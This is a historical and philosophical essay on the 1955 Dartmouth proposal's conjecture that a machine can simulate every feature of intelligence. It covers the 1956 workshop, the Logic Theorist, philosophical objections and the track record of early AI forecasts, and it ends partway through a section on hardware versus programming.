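# The Dartmouth Conjecture That a Machine Can Simulate Every Feature of Intelligence

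## The 1955 proposal and the summer of 1956

The Dartmouth conjecture is the claim that every feature of intelligence can in principle be described so precisely that a machine can simulate it. It comes from *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, dated 31 August 1955, in which John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon asked the Rockefeller Foundation to fund a summer of research at Dartmouth College in Hanover, New Hampshire. The proposal contains the first known use of the term "artificial intelligence", and many accounts date the field from the meeting that followed in 1956. People arguing about the conjecture have tended to treat three questions as one: whether a machine can simulate intelligence, whether people can describe how intelligence works, and how soon either would happen.

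### What the authors promised

The proposal states the conjecture in one sentence of its opening paragraph. Ten men would carry out a two-month study, which was "to proceed on the basis of the conjecture that every aspect of learning or ..." The conjecture was a working assumption. The proposal did not offer to prove it, include a test of it, or name a result that would count against it. The group would try to find out how to make machines use language, form abstractions and concepts, solve kinds of problems then reserved for people, and improve themselves. The authors thought that a well-chosen group could make "a significant advance" on one or more of these problems in a summer.

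Later accounts often misstate what the 1955 proposal assumed and promised. *AI Turns Fifty* (Cordeschi, 2007) says the meeting aimed to "examine" the conjecture, which the proposal took as an assumption. Judith Hertog, in *Dartmouth Alumni Magazine*, measures the summer against "the thinking machine McCarthy had envisioned", but the proposal did not promise such a machine. In the research plan he attached, Rochester wrote that work on machine originality would probably succeed in the end, but he could not tell "how many years or generations it would take". McCarthy himself hoped for more than the proposal promised. In *The Dartmouth Workshop* (2006), he recalled hoping for a breakthrough towards human-level AI, a machine that can do the full range of intellectual tasks a person can do.

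A well-known definition of the artificial intelligence problem is getting a machine to do what "would be called intelligent if a human were so behaving". This definition comes from a mailing list that McCarthy sent out after the workshop, though Cordeschi credits it to the 1955 proposal. A later copy of the proposal prints the mailing list at the end.

### Four authors, seven topics

Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Telephone Laboratories, had developed the statistical theory of information and applied the algebra of logic to switching circuits. He had proposed a chess program in 1950 and built small relay machines, including a mouse that searched a maze. Minsky, a junior fellow at Harvard, had built a simple learning machine with Dean Edmonds as an undergraduate and then written a Princeton thesis on neural nets. Rochester managed information research at IBM. He and another engineer had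 designed the IBM 701, a large computer in wide use by 1955, and he was simulating nerve nets on computers to test theories about the brain. McCarthy, an assistant professor of mathematics at Dartmouth, had worked on the theory of Turing machines (the standard abstract model of a computer) and on how machines might use languages.

They divided the problem into seven topics:

1. Automatic computers: a computer can simulate any machine that can do a job, and the authors saw programming, more than hardware, as the obstacle.
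2. Language: a large part of human thought may consist of manipulating words by rules of reasoning and rules of conjecture.
3. Neuron nets: how to arrange hypothetical neurons so that they form concepts.
4. The size of a calculation: a machine can solve a well-defined problem by trying every possible answer in order, but this is inefficient, so the field needed a theory of how complex a calculation has to be.
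5. Self-improvement: a truly intelligent machine would probably improve itself, and some schemes for this already existed.
6. Abstractions: what kinds there are, and how a machine could form them from sensory and other data.
7. Randomness and creativity: creative thinking may differ from merely competent thinking by a dose of randomness under the guidance of intuition.

This list includes two research traditions. The idea that thought consists of manipulating words by rules leads to symbolic AI, in which programs manipulate symbols by rules that people wrote. "Neuron nets" are what people now call neural networks. These are programs made of many simple connected units, and training on examples sets the strengths of the connections. The conjecture favours neither tradition, and two of its four authors had worked on nets.

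The individual plans also had different aims. Minsky planned a machine that would build an internal model of its surroundings and try out solutions there before acting. Shannon proposed to match simple model brains with simple environments and gradually make both more complex. McCarthy wanted an artificial language, about as concise as English, in which a computer could make conjectures and refer to its own progress on a problem. Rochester wanted machines to show originality, which he thought would need randomness.

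### The name and the money

McCarthy and Shannon were editing *Automata Studies*, a volume on the theory of abstract machines, and McCarthy was disappointed that so few of the papers dealt with making machines behave intelligently. He coined the term "artificial intelligence", he wrote, "to nail the flag to the mast". He also wanted to avoid association with the other available label, cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In a review of the essay collection *The Question of Artificial Intelligence*, he explained that he thought the cyberneticists' concentration on analog feedback was misguided, and that he didn't want to have to either accept the movement's founder, Norbert Wiener, as a guru or argue with him.

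The budget came to $13,500, of which $7,200 was for six salaries. The rest would cover two graduate students, travel, rent, a secretary and contingencies. Robert Morison, the foundation's director of biological and medical research, offered $7,500 for five weeks. In a letter of 30 November 1955, quoted by the Rockefeller Archive Center, he called the new field "very challenging for the long run" but "still difficult to grasp very clearly". He was willing to make "a modest gamble for exploring a new approach" but not to commit a large sum. McCarthy later said the reduced funding was one reason the participants never worked as a group. He gave more weight to the fact that they had their own research agendas and were hard to divert from them.

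### Eight weeks in Hanover

The organisers had expected more unity. In March 1956 Minsky bet his colleagues that by the start of the workshop they would have "an unprecedented agreement on philosophical and language matters". In May McCarthy sent Morison a list of eleven participants and said they would concentrate on programming a computer to form concepts and generalisations, though this might change once they met.

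Most of what is known about the workshop comes from the notes of two participants, Ray Solomonoff and Trenchard More. Solomonoff, then at a research company in New York, was working on how a machine could learn to predict. More was a student whom Rochester sent in his place for three weeks. Grace Solomonoff's *Ray Solomonoff and the Dartmouth Summer Research Project in Artificial Intelligence, 1956* draws on both sets of notes. Ray Solomonoff estimated that the workshop ran for roughly eight weeks, from about 18 June to 17 August, longer than the five weeks Morison offered and the six that histories often give. He listed twenty people who came, including one identified only as another visitor's friend, and many stayed a day or less.

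Only Ray Solomonoff, Minsky and McCarthy stayed for roughly the whole period, and Minsky is not among the four people listed in More's attendance record for the week of 16 July. Between three and about eight people came to a daily session on the top floor of the mathematics department, where one of them would usually lead a discussion of his own work.

One afternoon they looked up "heuristic" in the department's dictionary. In the sense the field adopted, a heuristic is a rule of thumb that shortens a search without guaranteeing success. The talks that summer show why they needed the word. On 23 July the British cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby described his homeostat, an electromechanical device that responded to instability by changing its own connections until it was stable again. Ray Solomonoff noted that it kept no memory of past solutions, so after learning a second task it took as long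 as before to return to the first. Trenchard More noted that its solving time grew exponentially with the number of units. McCarthy held that speeding up search was the only real problem.

The participants never settled on a common project. On 7 August McCarthy asked the others about working on chess, and Ray Solomonoff wrote down the replies. Minsky was "very much against chess" and wanted support for his own idea, a program that would prove geometry theorems using diagrams. Arthur Samuel of IBM thought checkers would work equally well. Rochester preferred exercises from a probability textbook but would go along with chess "if there is nothing better". Shannon found chess interesting but doubted its relevance.

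### The Logic Theorist

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon of the Carnegie Institute of Technology came for only a few days and brought the Logic Theorist, a program they had developed with J. C. Shaw at the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California. Some historians regard the Logic Theorist as the first AI program. *Executable Archaeology* (Moews and Shrager, 2026) points out that it was not yet completely running on any machine when they arrived. Until then its developers had tested it by hand, with Simon's wife, his children and some graduate students acting as the parts of the computer.

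The program looks for proofs in propositional logic, the logic of "not", "or" and "if … then", starting from the five axioms in Whitehead and Russell's *Principia Mathematica*. It works backwards from the target theorem. It first checks whether replacing the variables in an axiom or earlier theorem with other expressions produces the target (substitution). If not, it looks for a known statement of the form "if X, then the target" and makes X the new problem (detachment). For a target of the form "if p, then r", it can also look for a known "if p, then q" and try to prove "if q, then r" (chaining). It applies the same methods to each new problem, and the 1956 version stops taking up new problems after fifty substitution attempts.

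The proof of theorem 2.55 illustrates the method. The theorem, ∼p ⊃ ((p ∨ q) ⊃ q), states that if p is false, then "p or q" implies q. *Principia* defines "if A, then B" as "not-A or B", so the theorem is a series of alternatives joined by "or", and one of the axioms allows their order to change. The program uses that axiom to reduce the theorem to (p ∨ q) ⊃ (∼p ⊃ q), an earlier theorem, which completes the proof. These methods are heuristics because they can fail to prove true statements. For example, they cannot prove theorem 2.13, p ∨ ∼∼∼p.

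The first machine proof came in August 1956, on RAND's JOHNNIAC computer. In the experiments that followed, the program proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in the second chapter of *Principia*. In each proof, it could use every earlier theorem in the list, including those it had failed to prove. Around the same time, it found a proof of theorem 2.85 that was shorter than the published one. Simon showed it to Russell, who "responded with delight".

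Moews has since run the original 1956 program on a computer, probably for the first time, and it proved 40 of the 52 theorems. He first had to repair it, because one routine looped forever, some operations were undefined, and the program could recognise that a proof existed but could not print it. The conjecture requires a description precise enough for a machine to follow. The Logic Theorist fell short of that, although it described only one narrow ability and people could read it and carry it out. Simon's family and students could presumably work around gaps that stopped a computer.

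### Afterwards

McCarthy later called Newell and Simon "the stars of the show", though their reception at the time seems to have been cooler. Minsky described his own "perhaps surprisingly casual acceptance" of their work, and explained that he had simulated his geometry prover by hand in an hour or so.

The project produced no joint publication, and McCarthy missed the deadline for presenting its papers at a symposium that September. In a private summary, Ray Solomonoff said the project "wasn't very suggestive". He had got a report written and reproduced, met some interesting people and learned "how poor most thought in this field is". He conceded that the others might one day arrive at a thinking machine "simply by working more and more interesting special problems".

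The summer's main effect is usually said to have been to turn the field from modelling the brain towards symbolic methods, though how sharp the turn was is open to doubt. Minsky is the clearest case, since he gave up neural nets for symbols. He credited the change to Ray Solomonoff, whose paper that summer described a machine that would learn to predict by recombining symbols, rather than to the Logic Theorist. At a 2006 panel transcribed in *AAAI Fellows' Symposium* (Chao and Aggarwal, 2006), Edward Feigenbaum, a former student of Simon's, said he had sensed no discontinuity, and McCarthy said the field had been diverse before and stayed so. McCarthy also said that, to his surprise, the workshop had mattered more for its symbolic role in establishing AI than for its results. The turn to symbolic methods affected how people read the conjecture, because in symbolic AI describing an ability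 precisely means writing down its rules.

Dartmouth marked the seventieth anniversary with a conference in Hanover, *What Must Remain Human?*, from 29 to 31 October 2026, again with support from the Rockefeller Foundation. The organisers asked where AI improves human judgement and where it should never replace it.

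## What the conjecture claims and whether it could be true

Four expressions in the 1955 sentence determine how much it claims. "Every" makes the claim universal, so one feature of intelligence that no machine could simulate would refute it. The proposal didn't define intelligence, however, so a critic who found an ability that no machine could simulate would still have to argue that it was a feature of intelligence. "In principle" sets aside limits of time, money and human cleverness, since a description could exist even if nobody ever found it. "So precisely described" means described precisely enough for a machine to follow. "Simulate" limits the claim to what an intelligent being does, and leaves open whether a machine that did the same things would also have a mind.

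This wording makes the conjecture very hard to refute by experience, because seventy years of failing to program some ability would show only that nobody had found the description yet.

### Two premises

The reasoning behind the conjecture has two premises:

1. Every feature of intelligence has a precise description.
2. A machine can run any precise description and so reproduce the feature.

The main support for the second premise is the Church-Turing thesis, which the logicians Alonzo Church and Alan Turing put forward independently in 1936. The thesis is that a Turing machine can carry out every effective method. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) defines an effective method as a finite number of exact instructions that produce a result in a finite number of steps. A person could in principle follow them with paper and pencil, without insight or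 ingenuity. Turing also described a universal machine, which reads a description of any other Turing machine and carries out the same computation. Modern computers are practical versions of the universal machine.

The same idea applies to networks of neurons. In *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity*, McCulloch and Pitts (1943) treated a neuron as a unit that either fires or does not, so they could describe nets of neurons in propositional logic. A unit that fires only when both of its inputs fire behaves like the word "and". They found that any logical expression that meets certain conditions describes the behaviour of some net. In *General and Logical Theory of Automata*, John von Neumann treated such units as black boxes. He assumed only that each gives a definite response to a definite stimulus, and asked what larger systems of them could do. With this approach,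 one can describe a system's behaviour without specifying what its parts are made of.

The second premise needs one restriction, because a description can be exact without being a method. For example, we can precisely define a function that is 1 if a given computer program eventually stops and 0 if it runs for ever, but no Turing machine can compute that function for every program. The premise holds only if "precise description" means a step-by-step procedure. The first premise then has to be that some step-by-step procedure reproduces each feature of intelligence, which is nearly the whole conjecture. The Church-Turing thesis cannot establish that, because it concerns only what machines can do with a given procedure.

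### Two kinds of description

The first premise has two versions, which differ in what counts as a description. A description as program is any complete specification that a machine can run, whether or not a person can understand it. A description as explanation is an account of how an ability works that people can read, state and check. Newell, Shaw and Simon wrote the Logic Theorist to be both, but even a very simple neural network can be a program without being an explanation.

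The network reads handwritten digits. Each image is a grid of 28 by 28 pixels, so the network receives 784 numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel. For each of the ten digits it has 784 weights and one extra number, called a bias. To score an image as a possible 7, it multiplies each pixel value x by the matching weight w for 7, adds up the products and adds the bias b:

score for 7 = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₇₈₄x₇₈₄ + b

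It computes a score for each of the other nine digits in the same way and outputs the digit with the highest score. The rest of the program is 784 × 10 + 10 = 7,850 numbers.

*The MNIST Database*, by LeCun, Cortes and Burges, lists the results of many programs on a standard collection of handwritten digits, with 60,000 images for training and 10,000 by other writers for testing. A single-layer network of this kind misread 12.0% of the test images, or 8.4% when the researchers straightened slanted digits first.

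The 7,850 numbers determine the network's answer for any image. A person could work out that answer with a pencil, so the network is an effective method. A training procedure set the numbers by comparing the network's answers with the correct ones and adjusting the weights to reduce the error. Nobody wrote them as rules for recognising a 7. Plotting the weights for 7 as a picture shows where ink counts for or against a 7, but this falls short of explaining what makes a shape a 7. More accurate programs are usually harder to understand. The best entry in the list, with an error rate of 0.23%, combined the outputs of 35 networks, each with many layers.

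The network is evidence for the first premise in the program sense, but only for one small ability. It is not evidence that people can explain that ability, and would not be even if it made no errors.

### Search and learning

McCarthy and colleagues saw programming as the main obstacle and probably expected people to do much of the describing. Minsky soon set out an alternative in *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence* (1961). Minsky agreed that "in a sense" a computer can do only what it is told to do, but wrote that people who do not know how to solve a problem can still program a machine to search through a large space of attempted solutions, as long as they have a way to check whether an attempt succeeds.

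Minsky estimated that a full search of chess would involve about 10¹²⁰ move choices, far too many for any possible computer. Hill-climbing can shorten a search by changing each adjustable number slightly, seeing which changes improve the result, moving in that direction and repeating. Minsky noted that the effort of finding the right direction grows only in proportion to how many numbers there are. But he also saw that the method can stop at a result that no small change improves, even when better results exist elsewhere, and that on hard problems it often wanders because small changes make no difference. He doubted that any one simple mechanism would produce a general problem solver.

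Training a neural network is a form of hill-climbing, usually called gradient descent, that reduces the network's error. The people who train the network describe the goal and the learning procedure, and the procedure finds the network's weights.

The British mathematician Alan Turing (1950) had already proposed describing how a mind learns instead of describing its finished abilities. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, he estimated that about sixty programmers, working steadily for fifty years, might write a program that could pass for a person in conversation, "if nothing went into the wastepaper basket". He suggested instead writing a simpler program, something like a child's mind, and educating it. He expected that the machine's teacher would often be "very largely ignorant" of what was going on inside it. The conjecture also covers this approach, since the 1955 sentence begins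 with "every aspect of learning".

Some critics doubt that general intelligence has even this kind of description. Roitblat (2025), in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, points out that people supply a language model with its training data, its structure and its measure of success, so the machine only has to adjust its parameters. He argues that general intelligence "cannot be described with an explicit set of moves", because an intelligent being has to come up with the moves. His example is the problem of whether 31 dominoes can cover the 62 squares left on a chessboard when two opposite corners are removed. A computer could try one arrangement after another, but a person may notice that no arrangement can work, because each domino covers one black and one white square and the missing corners were the same colour.

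Roitblat is right that nobody could list in advance every move an intelligent being might think of, but a description of something that invents moves does not have to include the moves. Turing considered a similar puzzle about how a machine's rules could change as it learned if they already determined everything it would do. He answered that the basic rules, which he compared to the Constitution of the United States, stay the same, while learning changes only humbler, more temporary rules. Roitblat himself allows that general intelligence may be achievable after further inventions, so his disagreement with AI researchers is more about how soon that could happen than about the conjecture.

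Newell and Simon later made a stronger claim than the conjecture. In 1976 they stated the physical symbol system hypothesis, that a system that builds and transforms structures of symbols has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action. Sufficiency means that the right symbol-manipulating program would be intelligent, and necessity means that anything intelligent, including a person, must work by manipulating symbols, which the conjecture does not claim. If symbols are word-like items that stand for things, as Newell and Simon had in mind, an intelligent neural network without such symbols would refute their hypothesis but support the conjecture. Counting every number in a computer as a symbol would avoid this refutation, but the sufficiency claim would then amount to little more than the conjecture itself.

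### Rules of conduct and laws of behaviour

One old argument against the first premise, which Turing called the argument from informality of behaviour, is that people do not live by rules. A driver may have a rule to stop at a red light and go at a green one, but these rules don't cover a fault that turns both on together. A further rule could cover that case, and some other difficulty would then arise. Turing agreed that nobody could write rules for every eventuality, but denied that this shows people are not machines.

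His reason was that rules of conduct differ from laws of behaviour. A rule of conduct is something a person can be aware of and act on, such as stopping at a red light. A law of behaviour is a law of nature that applies to a person's body, such as "if you pinch him he will squeak". Anyone who tries to write out complete rules of conduct soon finds that there are none. Showing that there are no complete laws of behaviour would be much harder, because scientists look for such laws by observation and can never be sure they have looked long enough.

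Turing backed this up with a small program on the Manchester computer. It used 1,000 units of storage and, given a sixteen-figure number, replied with another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from the replies to predict its answer to a new number. The program completely described the behaviour, but an observer had no practical way to work it out from the replies.

The example is a good answer to anyone who infers that there are no laws because none are known. It is also a reason to be less optimistic about explaining intelligence, since people might study an ability for centuries without finding the program that produces it. Hubert Dreyfus's later argument against AI was largely about rules that people could write down, so Turing's distinction is relevant to how widely that argument applies.

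### The argument from physics

If laws of nature govern the body, there is a more direct argument that some program can reproduce intelligence:

1. The brain is a finite physical system.
2. A computer can simulate any finite physical system to any chosen degree of accuracy.
3. A computer can therefore simulate the brain, including whatever in it produces intelligent behaviour.

Nearly everyone who rejects an immaterial soul accepts the first step. The second step is less secure than it looks. John Searle, in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, says that the possibility of simulating the brain "follows trivially" from the Church-Turing thesis, because a computer can simulate anything that can be described precisely enough as a set of steps. But this assumes that the brain can be described that way, which is what the argument is supposed to show. The 1936 thesis is about people calculating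 by rote, and the arguments for it don't support a claim about physical systems in general.

The second step needs the claim that a computer can simulate any physical process, which the physicists David Deutsch and Stephen Wolfram proposed separately only in 1985. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats its truth as an open question. In 1981 Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards showed that a wave obeying a familiar equation could start from a computable state and then behave in a way no Turing machine can approximate, though nobody knows whether nature allows that starting state. Even if some physical processes are uncomputable, this matters little to the conjecture unless the brain relies on one, and nobody has shown that intelligence does.

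Another difficulty is that a digital computer moves in discrete steps, whereas the size of a nerve impulse varies continuously. Turing granted that a small error in that size could make a large difference later. A simulation would therefore drift away from the brain it copied. Turing thought this would not matter, because the simulation only has to give the right sort of answer. His example was a differential analyser, a continuous calculating machine, that gives the value of π with small errors. A digital computer could not predict the analyser's exact answer, but it could choose at random among values from 3.12 to 3.16, with 3.14 the most likely, and an observer would find it very hard to tell the two machines apart.

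### Landgrebe and Smith's reply

The most recent detailed reply to the argument from physics is Landgrebe and Smith's *Why machines will still not rule the world* (October 2026). They correctly object that the second step is a conjecture about physics, but they put more weight on the practical point that, even if true, it guarantees a simulation only to someone who already has the equations and the starting state. For a brain, this would mean specifying the quantum state of roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles, along with the surroundings it constantly exchanges energy and information with. Nobody has such a model or could measure the starting state, and they hold that nobody ever will.

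This is a strong reason to doubt that anyone will build an intelligent machine by copying a particular brain particle by particle, but simulating intelligence does not require such a copy. The digit-reading network contains no model of anyone's visual system, and the Logic Theorist found proofs without a model of Russell's neurons. The ability to read a 7 cannot depend on the exact state of 10²⁶ particles, because that state differs between any two people and changes from moment to moment in each of them, while the ability stays. The argument from physics uses the brain as evidence that at least one physical process produces intelligence. A program has to match what that process achieves, and a great many different programs might do so.

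Landgrebe and Smith's second argument, which does not depend on copying a brain, is that human behaviour and its surroundings are non-ergodic. A process is ergodic, roughly, when the average over one long history equals the average over many cases at once. They illustrate non-ergodicity with a gamble from the physicist Ole Peters, in which each round multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 or 0.6 with equal probability. Averaged over all possible players, wealth grows by 5% a round, because (1.5 + 0.6) / 2 = 1.05, but a single player who keeps going typically loses about 5% a round, because √(1.5 × 0.6) ≈ 0.949. A trained model learns from a sample of past cases, and the mathematical guarantee that it will do well on new cases assumes that they come from the same distribution. The guarantee fails if the world keeps producing situations from a different distribution.

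But a model can succeed without a guarantee, and people have no guarantee either. Landgrebe and Smith say that the human brain responds adequately to non-ergodic processes "without any preparation", and they describe their position as a strict materialism. They therefore accept that one physical system copes with a non-ergodic world. To rule out machines, they need a reason why no program could do what the brain does, and the unpredictability of the world cannot be that reason, since the brain faces it too. They also remark that even an exact simulation of a brain would not predict an open environment, but the brain does not predict it either, and the simulation would cope about as well as the original.

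Their disagreement with the conjecture is also narrower than their title suggests. Their thesis is that nobody can obtain the models in practice, and they write that this is compatible with "in-principle simulability". They apply the thesis to trained networks too, and expect machines to fail on material unlike anything in their training. They dismiss high benchmark scores partly because test answers leak into training data, but leaked answers do not explain how AI systems proved open mathematical conjectures in 2026.

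### Gödel's theorem and the Chinese room

In 1961 the philosopher John Lucas argued from Gödel's theorem that no machine can match a human mind. Kurt Gödel had shown that any consistent formal system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic has a true statement that it cannot prove. A program that proves theorems is such a system, and Lucas thought that a person could always see that the statement it could not prove was true. But the person can see only that if the system is consistent, the statement is true, and the system can prove that too. For a program as complicated as a human mathematician, nobody may be able to tell whether it is consistent. Turing had answered an earlier version of the argument in 1950. He pointed out that nobody had proved the human intellect free of similar limits, and that a person who can answer a question one machine cannot has not outdone all machines at once.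 People also make mistakes, so a machine that simulated a mathematician would have to make them too.

Searle's Chinese room argument, from 1980, disputes the claim that running the right program is enough for understanding, which the conjecture does not make. Searle imagines running by hand a program that answers questions in Chinese. His answers are as good as a native speaker's, yet he does not understand a word. He concludes that a program, which only manipulates symbols by their form, is not enough to give them meaning. One common reply is that the understanding would belong to the whole system of man, rules and records. Searle answered that he could memorise the rules, do everything in his head and still not understand Chinese. Turing would have asked why anyone should demand more of a machine than of other people, whose understanding everyone judges by what they say and do. The conjecture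 does not depend on who is right, because Searle accepts that a machine could behave as if it understood. He thinks a computer can simulate the brain as it can simulate the weather, and that a simulated mind is not a mind, just as a simulated storm is not wet. The comparison with weather is misleading for some abilities, such as proving theorems, because a machine can produce a real proof without understanding it.

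## How soon: the forecasts and what had arrived by 2026

The conjecture sets no date, and the proposal's only deadline was one summer for making an advance. *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (Muehlhauser, 2016), a study for the funder Open Philanthropy, quotes Claude Shannon, one of the proposal's four authors, at a 1961 panel discussion. Shannon said that if the brain is a machine, a computer with enough memory can in principle imitate it exactly, but somebody first has to describe the brain in full detail, and nobody could. In 1963 he wrote that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future", if they ever came. Others who believed the conjecture predicted a specific year.

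### Simon's four predictions

In 1957 Herbert Simon told the Operations Research Society of America that the world already had machines that think, learn and create. He said that in a "visible future" they would handle the same range of problems as the human mind. He gave no date for this, but he made four predictions for the next ten years. Simon (1998) recalled in an email that they appeared in a 1958 article he wrote with Allen Newell. *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020), a post on the blog Conversable Economist, reprints the wording.

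1. A computer would be the world chess champion, unless the rules barred it from competing. IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. The encyclopedia entry *A Prediction Ahead of its Time* records Simon's own comment that he was off by a factor of four.
2. A computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem. In 1996 a program at Argonne National Laboratory proved the Robbins conjecture, a question about the axioms of Boolean algebra that had been open since the 1930s. Anyone who thinks that result too minor can take the Riemann hypothesis, which a mathematician proved with an AI model in November 2026. In both cases people had supplied the statement, so the machines proved these theorems without discovering them.
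3. A computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value. Simon had some grounds for this, since the ILLIAC computer at the University of Illinois was already composing, and a judge he trusted found the results interesting. In 1997 an audience at the University of Oregon mistook a piece by David Cope's composing program for genuine Bach. But listeners at one concert are not "critics", and Simon gave no test, so this prediction has no clear date of success.
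4. Most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of qualitative statements about programs. They did not by 1967 and do not now. Simon went on regarding programs that simulate thought as psychological theories, as Gigerenzer and Goldstein show in a chapter on his work, but most psychologists did not follow him.

The first three predictions required only that a machine do something, so a description that worked as a program would satisfy them. The fourth has fared worst. It required people to understand the mind by writing programs, so the description also had to explain how the mind works. Deep Blue beat Kasparov by examining about 200 million chess positions a second, and nobody learned much from it about how he played.

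### Dates for human-level AI

Simon's most quoted forecast is from 1960, when he wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable of "any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser doubts that Simon meant human-level AI, because he went on to say that people would keep a comparative advantage in many jobs, including operating earth-moving equipment, some kinds of problem solving and face-to-face services.

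The context matters less than Muehlhauser suggests. Comparative advantage depends on relative productivity. If a machine is a hundred times as productive as a person at bookkeeping but only twice as productive at moving earth, it can be profitable to have the machine keep the books and the person move earth, although the machine is better at both. Simon could therefore expect machines to be capable of everything and people to still have jobs. He introduced the claim about capability with the word "technologically" and the claim about jobs with "economically". The full passage combines a mild forecast about employment with a very bold forecast about technology that failed.

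The mathematician and cryptologist I. J. Good gave the most explicit numbers. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, give or take a factor of 1½, which put it between about 1972 and 1989. The guess assumed that somebody would build one within a century, which he thought likely. He thought such a machine could design a better one, and that an "explosion" would follow. In 1962 he estimated 1978, at a cost of about $500 million, give or take a factor of ten. By 1970 his date for a machine that far surpassed any person was 1994, give or take ten years, which was sixteen years later than his 1962 estimate.

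Marvin Minsky made a vaguer forecast in 1961, when he was 33, saying that machines "may surpass us in general intelligence" within "our lifetime". This had not happened when he died in 2016, but because he said "may", the forecast was not plainly false. In 1967 he wrote more firmly that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation, which was wrong if a generation is thirty years.

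Histories of AI often quote a much more extreme forecast attributed to Minsky. In *Life* magazine in 1970, the journalist Brad Darrach quoted him as predicting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person "in from three to eight years". Minsky denied having said it and wrote a long rebuttal. Darrach's article, about a Stanford Research Institute robot called Shakey, contains plain errors. It misspells the robot's name, calls Alan Turing "Ronald", and describes the robot hurrying from office to office. Bertram Raphael, who worked on Shakey and spent a lot of time with Darrach, said that the team never demonstrated anything for him and that many of the direct quotations were imaginary or out of context.

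Minsky's denial isn't conclusive either. He later said that in those days he had shared John McCarthy's view that an intelligent system might take anywhere from four to four hundred years, but Muehlhauser found no record of him endorsing it before 1981. Still, Minsky wrote "within a generation" in 1967, so he would have had to become far more optimistic over three years in which the field mostly struggled. The quotation is poor evidence of what anyone in the field believed.

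### The 1972 survey and the Lighthill report

Simon, Good and Minsky were not a representative sample. In 1972 the British AI researcher Donald Michie asked 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field when computers would show intelligence at the adult human level. According to Muehlhauser, 27% answered within 20 years, 32% from 20 to 50 years, and 42% more than 50 years (rounded figures). So 59% expected it by 2022.

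Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, counts 63 respondents to Michie's survey and puts their median answer at fifty years, longer than in almost all later surveys. Grace also notes that forecasts people choose to publish tend to be more optimistic than survey answers. The survey shows that the boldest forecasts were not the common opinion by the early 1970s, but it cannot show what the field expected in 1956, because the respondents had sixteen years of experience since Dartmouth.

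In 1973 James Lighthill, a Cambridge applied mathematician, reviewed the field for Britain's Science Research Council and found that no part of it had produced the impact researchers had promised. He largely blamed the combinatorial explosion, in which the number of possibilities a program has to consider grows so fast with the size of the problem that methods that work on toy examples fail on real ones. The British government then ended support for AI research at all but two universities. American military funding also fell around this time.

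Historians disagree about how deep the setback went. The AI researcher Nils Nilsson called the decade from about 1975 a boom, because the promise of applications kept overall funding up. But according to the histories that Muehlhauser read, by the mid-1970s most researchers had stopped expecting human-level AI soon. The commercial excitement of the early 1980s was mainly about expert systems, programs that apply specialists' rules to a narrow task.

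### Why the forecasts were wrong

Many early researchers thought chess contained the core of intelligence. They reasoned that if a few general principles governed all intelligent behaviour, chess was as good a place as any to find them, and they would apply to everything else. But the methods that made computers good at chess mostly did not carry over to other tasks.

Researchers also judged how hard a task was for a machine by how hard it was for a person. Computers of the 1950s could already do long calculations that only highly trained people could do by hand, and nobody had much reason to think that understanding an English sentence would be harder. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) connects this mistake with Moravec's paradox, the observation, named after the roboticist Hans Moravec, that abstract reasoning takes little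 computation while seeing and moving take a great deal. People see and move without effort, so they don't notice how much computation it takes. Hubert Dreyfus had criticised the forecasts since 1965 on related grounds.

Past forecasts suggest that experts and non-experts alike find it hard to predict when human-level AI will arrive. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) analysed 95 forecasts that gave a timeline. Armstrong reduced each to a single year, using the midpoint of any range. Of the 62 expert forecasts, 21 (34%) put human-level AI between 16 and 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 non-expert forecasts (39%). The 15 forecasts whose dates had already passed showed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala also tested the joke that forecasters expect AI just in time to save them from death. They found little support for it, since only 12 of 55 dates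 fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

These forecasts are not a random sample. Muehlhauser sorted 65 individual forecasts from a collection with the same origin and found that about 70% came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a close circle of futurists from the 1990s, and people whom one blogger interviewed in 2011 and 2012. The similarity between expert and non-expert forecasts is still a good reason to distrust anyone's exact date, but it doesn't mean that the true date must be later than forecasters expect, because guesses can be too early or too late.

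Armstrong and Sotala trace part of the difficulty to the difference between grind and insight. People can estimate fairly well how long a large amount of known work will take, but not when someone will have a new idea. Their example of a problem needing insight was the Riemann hypothesis. Its age suggested to them that a solution was probably not close, but it was proved fourteen years later.

### Were the Dartmouth predictions "very wrong"?

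Armstrong and colleagues wrote in 2014 that the Dartmouth predictions were obviously "very wrong". They said that all the tasks had proved much harder than the proposal claimed, and that nobody had completed them "even today". But they found the full proposal careful and well organised, and thought that a reasonable observer in 1955 would have trusted it.

Their verdict is too harsh, because it treats the four aims as things McCarthy and his colleagues expected to finish. The group said they would try to find out how to make machines do these things, and expected a significant advance on at least one of them. It is debatable whether the summer produced even one, since Newell and Simon had designed the Logic Theorist before they arrived. McCarthy and his colleagues were probably overconfident about what ten people could do in a summer, but that is a much smaller error than forecasting human-level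 AI for about 1980, as Simon and Good did in the early 1960s. The remark that nobody had completed the tasks was fair in 2014 but is now out of date for at least some of them.

### Programs or machines?

Later events can also test the proposal's claim that programming, more than hardware, was the main obstacle. The proposal granted that the computers of 1955 might be too slow and have too little memory for many of the brain's higher functions.

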